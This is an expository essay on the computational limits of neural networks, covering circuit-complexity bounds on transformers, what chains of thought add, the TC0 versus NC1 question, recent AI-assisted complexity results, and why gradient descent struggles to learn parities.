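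They proved that no such machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one detector depends on every point in the picture. Suppose there are n points and no detector depends on more than k of them. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are black, so the machine's total, averaged over all rearrangements, must still give the right answers. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black points. It must be above the threshold when m is odd but not when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times between m = 0 and m = n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

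A network with one hidden layer can solve the same problem. It has n hidden units, and unit j switches on if at least j of the inputs are 1. The output is the sum of the units with alternating weights, starting with +1. If three inputs are 1, the first three units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are 1, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

Minsky and Papert knew that their theorems did not cover networks with more layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to such networks would be sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Research on them declined in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

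### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

The modern theorems are about networks with many layers, but a fixed number of them. They compare the network with a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of gates that each output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Three classes of problems matter here:

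- AC0: circuits of constant depth, with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, but with threshold gates as well, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1.
- NC1: circuits of gates with at most two inputs, and depth proportional to log n.

Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a small circuit of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace a threshold gate. The network above for odd and even numbers is a two-level threshold circuit, so that problem, called parity, is in TC0.

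William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer adds and multiplies numbers, and its attention step also takes exponentials and divides. A threshold circuit of constant depth can do each of these operations if the numbers have few enough digits. The hardest step is adding up contributions from all n tokens at once, but this is a kind of counting, which threshold gates do well. The transformer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so a longer text needs more gates but no more depth. A network with L layers therefore becomes a circuit whose depth is proportional to L.

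The proof assumes that each number inside the network has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For a text of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 bits are just enough to record a position in the text. Real networks usually use a fixed 16 bits or fewer for most of their calculations, so the assumption allows more precision than they use. Without such a limit the proof fails, because a single number could hold the whole input in its digits, as in the constructions that store a Turing machine's tape this way.

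### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Suppose five objects are in the order A B C D E, and each instruction in a list swaps the objects in two positions. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives B E C D A, and swapping 1 and 3 after that gives C E B D A. The task is to read a list of n swaps and give the final order.

A machine that reads one swap at a time needs very little memory, since five objects have only 120 possible orders, but it takes n steps to process n swaps. A parallel method is faster because two consecutive swaps combine into a single rearrangement of the five positions, and so do two consecutive rearrangements. A list of 1,000 swaps shrinks to 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds to one. The number of rounds is about log₂ n, so the problem is in NC1.

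David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. His main idea was to make rearrangements imitate an AND gate. For two rearrangements a and b, the sequence is a, then b, then undo a, then undo b. Without a and its undoing, b and its undoing cancel, and vice versa, so the objects end up in a new order only if both a and b are present. With five objects, one can choose a and b so that the combined result can serve as an a or a b in a larger construction, whereas with four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually produces no change. Each level of nesting makes the list of rearrangements four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² rearrangements, which is polynomial in n.

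If a transformer of fixed depth could track the swaps in lists of every length, the problem would be in TC0, and so would everything else in NC1, which would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on transformers is conditional.

If the conjecture is true, the theorem rules out a single network that works for all lengths, but it implies little about any particular length. If each round of pairing took two layers, a network with 60 layers could do 30 rounds and track about a billion swaps.

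### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, the transformer can write down the current order after every swap. Each new token then depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so a few layers can compute it, and n tokens are enough for n swaps. The transformer is no longer limited to TC0 because the number of sequential steps now grows with the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the number of chain-of-thought steps affects what a transformer can compute in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). The results in the last two rows below assume a slightly modified normalisation step.

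| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need a working memory of about log n bits |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading, including the swaps |
| Up to a polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

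Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T intermediate tokens can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and attention fetches that gate's inputs from earlier tokens. The construction uses constant numerical precision and a network width that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

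The last row of the table also implies a limit. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win from a given position in chess, generalised to n by n boards, takes exponential time. Therefore no single transformer of this kind can do it for every n with polynomially many tokens. This limit does not depend on any conjecture, but it applies to every computer program.

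### Limits that need no conjecture

Researchers have also proved unconditional limits specific to transformers, but only by restricting the network further, usually in its precision, attention or width.

Michael Hahn proved some of the first such limits in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). He first considered hard attention, in which each attention head copies information from a single position instead of averaging over many. Hahn showed that some of the input symbols can be fixed so that all the heads attend to them. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, whereas parity depends on all of them. No network of this kind can therefore compute parity at every length, or check whether two kinds of brackets match. For ordinary averaging attention, Hahn proved that changing one symbol in a text of n symbols changes the output by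 an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. Changing one bit always reverses the parity, so the network's confidence in the right answer must fall as the text gets longer. Qiao and colleagues' bound for arithmetic relies on the same effect.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that a network with averaging attention can represent parity if its position codes grow fast enough with the length of the text. Whether a transformer can represent parity therefore depends on assumptions about its internal numbers that most summaries of these theorems leave out.

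Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu studied transformers of limited width in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). Their task is a chain of lookups through L tables in the prompt, where the answer found in each table is the key for the next. In a decoder, the usual design for language models, each position can use only the tokens before it, so the order of the tables can prevent the network from doing the lookups as it reads. They proved that a decoder with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of n to answer every such prompt correctly. This was the first unconditional bound for decoders with any fixed number of layers. The proof limits how much information each position can pass on, and it doesn't need to settle what TC0 can compute, because TC0 allows any polynomial number of gates. Adding one layer or a chain of thought makes the task exponentially easier.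 The theorem therefore gives a different hard task for each depth and doesn't identify a single task that is hard for all depths.

Steifer's own theorem is about networks that mix attention with recurrent layers, as some recent open models do. The recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, read the text from left to right and update a fixed-size memory. In Steifer's task, the network reads n bits and then a position j, and must output whether the j-th bit differs from the parity of the whole string. A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can do this in a single pass, at constant precision. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, and attention retrieves the bit.

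Each component has a drawback when used alone. A purely recurrent network has to store the string before it receives the position of the bit it needs. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings with an even number of 1s. If the memory has fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible states, two of these strings leave it in the same state. They differ at some position j, so the correct answers for that j differ, but the network gives the same answer to both. It therefore needs at least n − 1 bits of memory, and further computation cannot recover information it did not store.

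A pure attention network fails because of the parity. With constant precision, fixed depth and a width proportional to log n, its forward pass lies in AC0, and Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that parity does not. A circuit of depth d made of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least

2^(Ω(n^(1/(d−1))))

gates to compute parity, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". A scratchpad, or chain of thought, helps only if it is long. A circuit can check all possible scratchpads of S tokens at once, and their number is exponential in S. The whole calculation then has constant depth and a number of gates exponential in S, so by Håstad's bound S must grow at least as a power of n. Steifer contrasts this with the study behind Olmo Hybrid, an open model with 7 billion parameters. That study allows precision to grow with log n, and its limit on attention depends on an unproved conjecture.

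Assuming constant precision thus makes an unconditional theorem possible, because it moves the network down from TC0 to AC0, a class whose limits complexity theorists know how to prove. The assumption is also fairly realistic, although Steifer lets some sums inside a layer use more digits before the result is rounded. But the task that the theorem rules out in one pass is a simple one, and adding a single recurrent layer makes it possible.

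### Why nobody has separated TC0 from NC1

*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, still listed the separation as open on 10 August 2026. By its account, even a proof that some problem solvable in exponential time lies outside TC0 was missing. (This is the version of TC0 in which somebody may design the circuit for each length separately. If one short program has to generate all the circuits, such a proof is easy.)

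One obstacle is the natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Most successful proofs that a class of circuits is too weak, including Håstad's, rely on a property that no function in the class has but most random functions do. A program can check for this property fairly quickly from a function's table of values.

Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions. Each is determined by a short secret key, but nobody without the key can tell it apart from a random function in a feasible time. A proof of the usual kind that a problem lies outside a class relies on a property that random functions usually have and functions in the class never do. If the class contains pseudorandom functions, checking for that property would distinguish them from random ones, so the proof would break their security. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidate pseudorandom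 functions that circuits in TC0 can compute. As long as these are secure, a proof that some problem lies outside TC0 has to take a different form.

The barrier is itself conditional on the security of those functions. An algorithm that broke them would remove this obstacle unless other secure functions in TC0 could replace them, but it would not supply the missing proof.

A second line of work suggests that the missing proof may be close to known ones. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about

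n^(1 + c^(−d))

wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. The same limit applies to tracking swaps, because the final order reveals whether the number of swaps was odd. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that if the bound held for every c greater than 1, for a suitable NC1-complete problem, TC0 and NC1 would be different. A smaller c gives a stronger bound. At depth 10 and with n equal to a million, c = 2.41 requires only 0.2 per cent more than a million wires, while c = 1.1 would require about 200 million.

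The swaps show why such a modest-looking bound would be enough. Suppose a threshold circuit of constant depth could combine n rearrangements with n³ wires. A list of a million would need 10¹⁸ wires. Splitting the list into groups of 10, with a 1,000-wire circuit for each, takes only 100 million wires and leaves 100,000 rearrangements. Groups of 32 then take about the same number of wires in total and leave 3,125. Groups of 180 again take about as many and leave 18, which one last circuit combines. The whole construction is four times as deep but has only about 300 million wires.

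If a polynomial-size circuit of constant depth solves this problem, then so do circuits with n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at greater depths d, for some c above 1. Proving that no such circuits exist for any c above 1 would therefore prove that no polynomial-size circuit of constant depth solves the problem. But *TC0 wires* reports no improvement on the constant 2.41 for parity or for any NC1-complete function.

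### The results of autumn 2026

AI systems have since settled several famous questions in complexity theory, one of which at first seems relevant to transformers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about circuits that add and multiply numbers. *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (Lowengrub, 2026) describes it as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

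The conjecture compares two formulas for a square matrix. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger matrices have many more terms, but the only difference is still that the permanent has no minus signs. A circuit of polynomial size can compute the determinant. The new proofs establish that none can compute the permanent. As Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's version requires a size of at least

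exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

and OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so either bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. Both are far below the best known method for the permanent, which takes about 2ⁿ operations.

VP ≠ VNP doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply numbers, whereas the circuits that describe a transformer can inspect individual bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in November that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. The proofs don't establish the corresponding statement for ordinary circuits. Even that statement would leave open whether TC0 and NC1 are equal, because it concerns a very hard counting problem and circuits deeper than those of NC1. Fortnow judges that the proofs supply no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include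 TC0 and NC1.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the following day, examines OpenAI's proof about how many operations it takes to multiply matrices. Part of that proof implies that any circuit of two-input gates needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some positive but unknown η, to check whether a list contains repeated entries. The audit translated this part into a statement about ordinary circuits and checked it in Lean. Proving a bound above every constant multiple of n had been a long-standing barrier for ordinary circuits. But a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can find repeated entries by comparing all the pairs at once, so the problem is in AC0. Therefore no bound for this problem could show that anything in NC1 lies outside TC0.

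Experts disagree about how soon further separations will be proved. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels "not far". Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one by human or machine. Such a proof, Fortnow remarks, would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of a neural network's weights fails at problems like finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question about swaps, since TC0 and NC1 could be equal even if P and NP are not.

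AI systems have also refuted conjectures that other limits depended on. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. By the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some c greater than 0. A stronger form holds that, as the conditions involve more variables, the best possible method gets arbitrarily close to trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's refutation, announced on 26 October 2026, is an algorithm that takes about

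2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O means "at most a constant multiple of". The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so both forms of the hypothesis are false. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still strong enough to refute them.

The refutation does not help solve such problems in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the refutation's own settings, that the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search until the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

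The TC0 bound for transformers and the theorems of Hahn, of Chen, Peng and Wu, and of Steifer do not depend on either form of the hypothesis. The results that do are mostly about running time. For example, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that, if the strong hypothesis holds, no algorithm can calculate attention accurately in much less than n² steps for numbers above a certain size. Alman and Hantao Yu argued in 2024 that faster alternatives to attention must fail at some tasks that transformers can do, such as finding the most similar pair in a large collection of documents.

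Computational Complexity notes that the failure of the two hypotheses does not make their consequences false. One consequence concerns the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to find, among n lists of 0s and 1s, two that never have a 1 in the same place. No known algorithm solves it in substantially fewer than n² steps when the lists are long enough. A limit on attention that assumes this problem is hard remains a valid conditional result, but the assumption has lost its main support.

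The exponential time hypothesis also implied a limit on chains of thought, but that argument no longer works. A computer can simulate t intermediate tokens in roughly (n + t)² steps, so if 3-SAT took at least 2^(cn) steps, a transformer would need at least about 2^(cn/2) tokens to solve the worst cases. If P ≠ NP, no program can solve every case of 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of tokens would still not be enough for a transformer.

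### Unbounded inputs and human limits

These theorems concern inputs of unbounded length, so none of them rules out a generally intelligent transformer, even one restricted to a single forward pass. For any fixed maximum length, some network gives the right answer to every list of swaps in one pass, and the TC0 bound doesn't give a length at which a network of a given size must fail. The bound also can't rule out a near-maximal discounted Legg–Hutter score, because on any fixed universal machine, a network with a large enough table of AIXI's actions achieves one.

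Deployed systems usually don't stop after one pass. The TC0 bound does not cover models that write out intermediate steps or networks with suitable recurrent layers. It limits only how much such systems can compute between one token and the next. This could make some answers take more time or computation, but it does not prevent the systems from reaching them.

People have similar limits. Someone who sees a written list of a hundred swaps for one second cannot give the final order. Given more time, people work through the list one swap at a time, as a chain of thought does. Without paper, they still make mistakes on long lists. A person who handles each swap correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 swaps without a mistake, and almost no chance of completing 10,000.

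Proving from the TC0 bound that transformers cannot be generally intelligent would require separating TC0 from NC1. It would also require a definition of general intelligence that no human would meet, because it would demand exact answers for inputs of every length without any intermediate steps.

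## What training can find

Theorems about what networks can represent do not rule out a generally intelligent network, but training would still have to find its weights. Gradient descent fails to learn some functions that a small network can compute and that another method learns easily.

### A hidden subset of bits

The standard example is a version of parity. Someone secretly chooses k of d positions. Each training example is a random string of d bits, labeled by whether the number of 1s in the chosen positions is odd or even. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer is again enough to represent the answer, and that it needs only k + 1 units.

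A suitable algorithm also finds the subset easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Suppose there are three positions, and the learner sees that 110 is odd, 011 is even and 001 is odd. Then

s₁ + s₂ is odd
s₂ + s₃ is even
s₃ is odd.

The third line gives s₃ = 1, so the second gives s₂ = 1 and the first gives s₁ = 0. The hidden positions are 2 and 3. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions for any d in polynomial time, usually from a few more than d examples.

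Gradient descent does much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10d hidden units on randomly chosen parities of d-bit inputs. The networks could represent all of these parities, but with inputs of about 30 bits they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

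Gradient descent on a whole data set uses averages. Let p(x) be +1 if the label is even and −1 if it is odd, and let N(x) be the network's output. If the error is the average of ½(N − p)² over all inputs, its gradient with respect to a weight w is

average of (N · ∂N/∂w) − average of (p · ∂N/∂w).

Only the second average depends on the hidden subset. It measures how well the label correlates with ∂N/∂w.

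Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero, and they are perpendicular vectors in a space of 2^d dimensions. If the average of (∂N/∂w)² is G², then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared correlations of ∂N/∂w with all 2^d parities add up to G², and their mean is G²/2^d. With 100 bits and G = 1, the correlation with a parity is typically about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. Detecting it by averaging random examples would take about 10³⁰ of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved such a bound for every architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help unless G becomes enormous.

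Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that any method that relies only on slightly inaccurate averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to learn parities. His theorem shows that each such method fails on some parity, but not that a particular one, such as the parity of all d bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir proved that every fixed parity is hard for networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent. The number of steps needed for meaningful progress grows exponentially with k, the number of bits in the parity. Because of its constants, the theorem applies only when k is very large. With 3,000 hidden units, 3,000 input bits, a million steps and noise of 0.01, it requires k to be at least about 1,600, although training already fails in experiments at about 30 bits.

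*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) found that training can fail because the ground is too flat, even without the bad hollows that might trap the walker in LeCun's fog. It studies tree tensor networks, simplified models that can compute parity but that gradient descent cannot efficiently train to do so. It proves that these models have no bad hollows when each function is represented by the smallest weights that produce it. But near a half-learned parity of n bits, a small step reduces the error by at most roughly the step's length raised to a power of at least n/2. With 60 bits, a step of 0.1 would reduce the error by something like 10⁻³⁰.

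Parity is easier to learn when the hidden subset is small. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least about d^(k−1) steps, where d is the number of input bits and k is the number in the hidden subset. With 100 input bits, the conjectured minimum is about 10,000 steps for three hidden bits and 10¹⁸ for ten. Boaz Barak and colleagues studied small subsets in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). According to *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025), they found that training moves gradually towards the right subset before accuracy visibly improves.

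Different training examples can also help. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) that gradient descent can learn parities if some of the inputs are not uniformly random. Suppose that each bit is 0 nine times out of ten and that there are five hidden bits. With 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1, the average product of the label and a hidden bit is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, but for any other bit it is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. This difference reveals which bits are hidden. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) reports a proof that transformers can also solve the problem on uniform inputs, using about log k reasoning steps for k hidden bits. In effect, the steps break one large parity into many small ones.

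### Building a learner into the starting weights

In practice, people usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch. A single example gives far more information about a hidden subset than a noisy average does. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this to prove that if some algorithm learns a class of yes-or-no functions from random examples in polynomial time with accuracy α, then a polynomial-size network trained by SGD on one example at a time can learn the same class. Training takes polynomially many steps, and the network's accuracy approaches α as the inputs get longer. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target.

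The proof builds the other algorithm into those weights. It relies mainly on an activation function that equals 2 for every input above 1.5 and −2 for every input below −1.5. The derivative is zero on these flat parts, so gradient descent leaves the weights into the unit unchanged. The network can therefore contain a logic circuit that training never damages. For example, a unit can compute AND by adding two signals, each 2 for "true" or −2 for "false", and subtracting 2. The total is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise, so it always falls on a flat part.

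The algorithm also needs a memory that changes during training. Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. The circuit controls whether the gradient reaches that weight, and Abbe and Sandon choose the step size so that an update exactly reverses the sign. The gradient is zero whenever the network answers correctly, so the network can store something only after a wrong answer. During the learning phase, it therefore guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite of its guess. When the guess is right, the output is wrong, so the update stores the example with its correct label.

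For parity on n bits, the network stores about 2n examples in this way, which is enough to determine the subset, and then solves the equations. This counts as training by SGD, although the network uses the gradients only to write to memory.

The construction still works if noise shifts every weight by up to 1/(n²t) at each training step, where n is the number of input bits and t is the number of steps. With 100 bits and 10,000 steps, that limit is 10⁻⁸.

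Abbe and Sandon also proved a lower bound for training on large batches. If each step uses the average gradient over m fresh examples and adds random noise of size σ, the final accuracy is at most

½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

J is the total size of the updates the same training would make on random labels, and C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. With very large batches, the last factor is tiny, so accuracy stays near one half unless J/σ is huge. With a batch of one, the bound exceeds 1 whenever J/σ is at least one half, so it doesn't contradict the possibility theorem. The bound applies to every choice of starting weights.

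Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that numerical precision matters too. If gradients are accurate to about one part in 1,024, some network trained on batches of fewer than 128 examples can still imitate any efficient learner. At that precision, with batches much larger than a million examples, SGD can do no more than a method that receives only noisy averages.

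### Why ordinary training is different

Like the argument that some network can simulate any intelligent program, the theorem supports only a conditional conclusion. If an efficient algorithm could learn intelligent behaviour from labelled examples, SGD on some network could learn it too. But engineers would first have to know an algorithm that works, or search for one as universal search does, and the network would then only be a roundabout way of running it. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to do this. They present the theorem as evidence that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints".

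Random starting weights are one such constraint. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used the fact that an ordinary fully connected network with random starting weights treats all its inputs alike. If it can learn a function, it can learn it just as well with the inputs reordered or some of their signs reversed. So if the whole family of altered functions is too hard to learn, the original is too.

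One example is the sum of d inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. The rule is short, and a network could be designed to compute it without any training. But if a standard network could learn the sum from slightly noisy labels, the same training could learn it even when an unknown set of the inputs had their signs reversed. That would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If it is intractable, SGD cannot learn the sum in polynomial time from the usual random initialization.

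### Functions that no efficient method can learn

If secure pseudorandom functions exist, cryptography also provides functions that no efficient learner can learn, even with Gaussian elimination. A modest network could compute one of the pseudorandom functions behind the natural-proofs barrier by storing the function's secret key in its weights. An efficient learner that saw some of the function's inputs and outputs, and then predicted further outputs better than chance, would break the function's security, because nobody can make such predictions for a truly random function and the learner's success would therefore tell the two kinds of function apart.

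Cryptographers can construct pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so this result depends on assuming that they do. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains why some assumption is unavoidable. If P equalled NP, a program could quickly find a small circuit that fits a given set of examples, whenever such a circuit exists. The obstacle to learning is computing time rather than data, because a learner with unlimited time could learn any polynomial-size circuit from polynomially many examples.

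Some of the functions that are hard to learn are very simple networks. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) considers functions that apply a wave, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs, and extends earlier hardness results from gradient methods to all polynomial-time algorithms. Zhao discusses a similar result for a class of two-layer networks. Without assumptions about the data, the class includes prediction problems as hard as breaking a code, but Zhao cautions that this doesn't mean practical networks are unlearnable.

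Changing what the training examples contain can make an intractable learning problem easy. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, studied a single artificial neuron that repeatedly reads the input and its own earlier outputs. With suitable weights, it can simulate any polynomial-time computation. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn such neurons from inputs and final answers alone. But if the examples show every intermediate output, learning is efficient, because each output is then a labelled example of the same simple rule. Magen and colleagues also trained such a neuron on 4,000 records of an image classifier's internal activity, and it agreed with the classifier on 99.5 per cent of test images.

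These theorems imply little about human tasks. They show that no system with feasible resources can learn everything that is easy to compute, which puts a practical limit on Hassabis's idea of an architecture that can learn anything computable. People would face the same limit if their brains do only what an efficient algorithm could do, and nobody learns to read encrypted messages by looking at examples. When a child learns a language, some feasible process has learned it from the child's experience and inborn abilities. The theorems don't determine whether gradient descent could do the same from a random start and a collection of text. Showing that human-like behaviour is also intractable to learn takes a further argument, such as the Ingenia theorem, which is presented as a proof of this.

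### A preference for simple functions

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that does well on some problems must have an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that this bias cannot come from a lack of capacity. Standard networks learned to reproduce every label in a set of training photographs even when the labels were random. The same networks could have memorised the true labels without learning anything useful about new photographs, but when trained on the true labels they also learned to classify new photographs.

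Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found a strong bias toward simple functions even before training. They gave a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs millions of random settings of its weights, and recorded which function each setting produced. Simple functions appeared again and again, although the same function would almost never have appeared twice if all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. They estimated complexity by how far a function's table of outputs could be compressed.

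In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference matters for learning. They weakened it by increasing the spread of the starting weights. The altered networks could still fit their training examples but did worse on new ones when the target was simple. This is good evidence that the preference helps, at least for small networks learning yes-or-no functions.

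A function with a short program may not be simple for a network. A program can compute the parity of a string of bits in a line or two, but flipping any one bit changes the answer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that found transformers can represent such sensitive functions but have difficulty learning them, because the error oscillates strongly around the relevant weights. The architecture and training method thus affect which functions count as simple, much as the choice of universal machine affects Kolmogorov complexity.

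Training can nevertheless find real algorithms. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, examines the inner workings of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network used Fourier structure, in effect representing numbers as rotations and combining them, rather than simply storing the answers.

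Researchers can also train a network to prefer short programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated random programs for a universal machine, ran them for a limited time and trained networks to predict their outputs. Short programs appear more often in such a sample, so the data roughly follow the weights that Solomonoff induction uses. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

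Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that the best possible predictor for such data approaches Solomonoff induction as the limits on the programs are relaxed. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find this predictor. No single network can fully match Solomonoff induction, because it is not computable. The data also still depend on the choice of universal machine.

### Longer inputs than in training

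A good test of whether a network has learned a general rule is to give it longer inputs than it saw in training. Results vary widely even for addition, where a trained language model failed on longer sums but controllers that worked one step at a time handled far longer ones.

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. In their experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting but not on ordinary addition or parity. They did much better on addition when the digits were reversed and marked to show which belonged together, because this shortened the program.

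Xinting Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They proved that an idealised learner will generalise to all lengths on a certain class of tasks, once its training examples are long enough. In their experiments, the theory largely predicted which tasks real transformers would generalise on. The idealised learner always finds the simplest transformer that fits the examples, by a particular measure, but gradient descent, which trains real transformers, might not.

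The length of the examples a learner needs depends on the kind of rule. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li considered learners that choose the simplest rule that fits the examples. If the target is a machine with n internal states that reads its input once, seeing all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols is enough. A machine for the parity of all the bits has two states, one for even and one for odd, so the seven strings of at most two bits, including the empty one, determine the rule for every length. A transformer trained on far more examples may still fail, because it does not favor the same rules as a learner that picks the machine with the fewest states. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, Chen and colleagues proved that no program can calculate a sufficient length in general from the size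 of the grammar.

### Arbitrary targets and structured ones

Proofs that a function is hard to learn rely on the function being one of a large family of possible functions. A gradient carries almost no information about a random parity because there are 2^d equally likely parities, and a learner cannot predict a pseudorandom function because its key could be any of a huge number. A proof that a method fails on most members of a family, or on at least one, does not show that the method fails on a particular target outside the family.

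Some targets have a structure that gradient descent can use. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1 and the target is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The last term is a parity of three bits, which by itself would take longer to find among many irrelevant inputs. Here the network can first detect x₁, which correlates with the target directly. This makes x₁x₂ easier to find, and then x₁x₂x₃. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call this a staircase. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that networks that treat all inputs alike can learn a function of a few relevant inputs efficiently, in a sense they define precisely, only if the function has a property of this kind.

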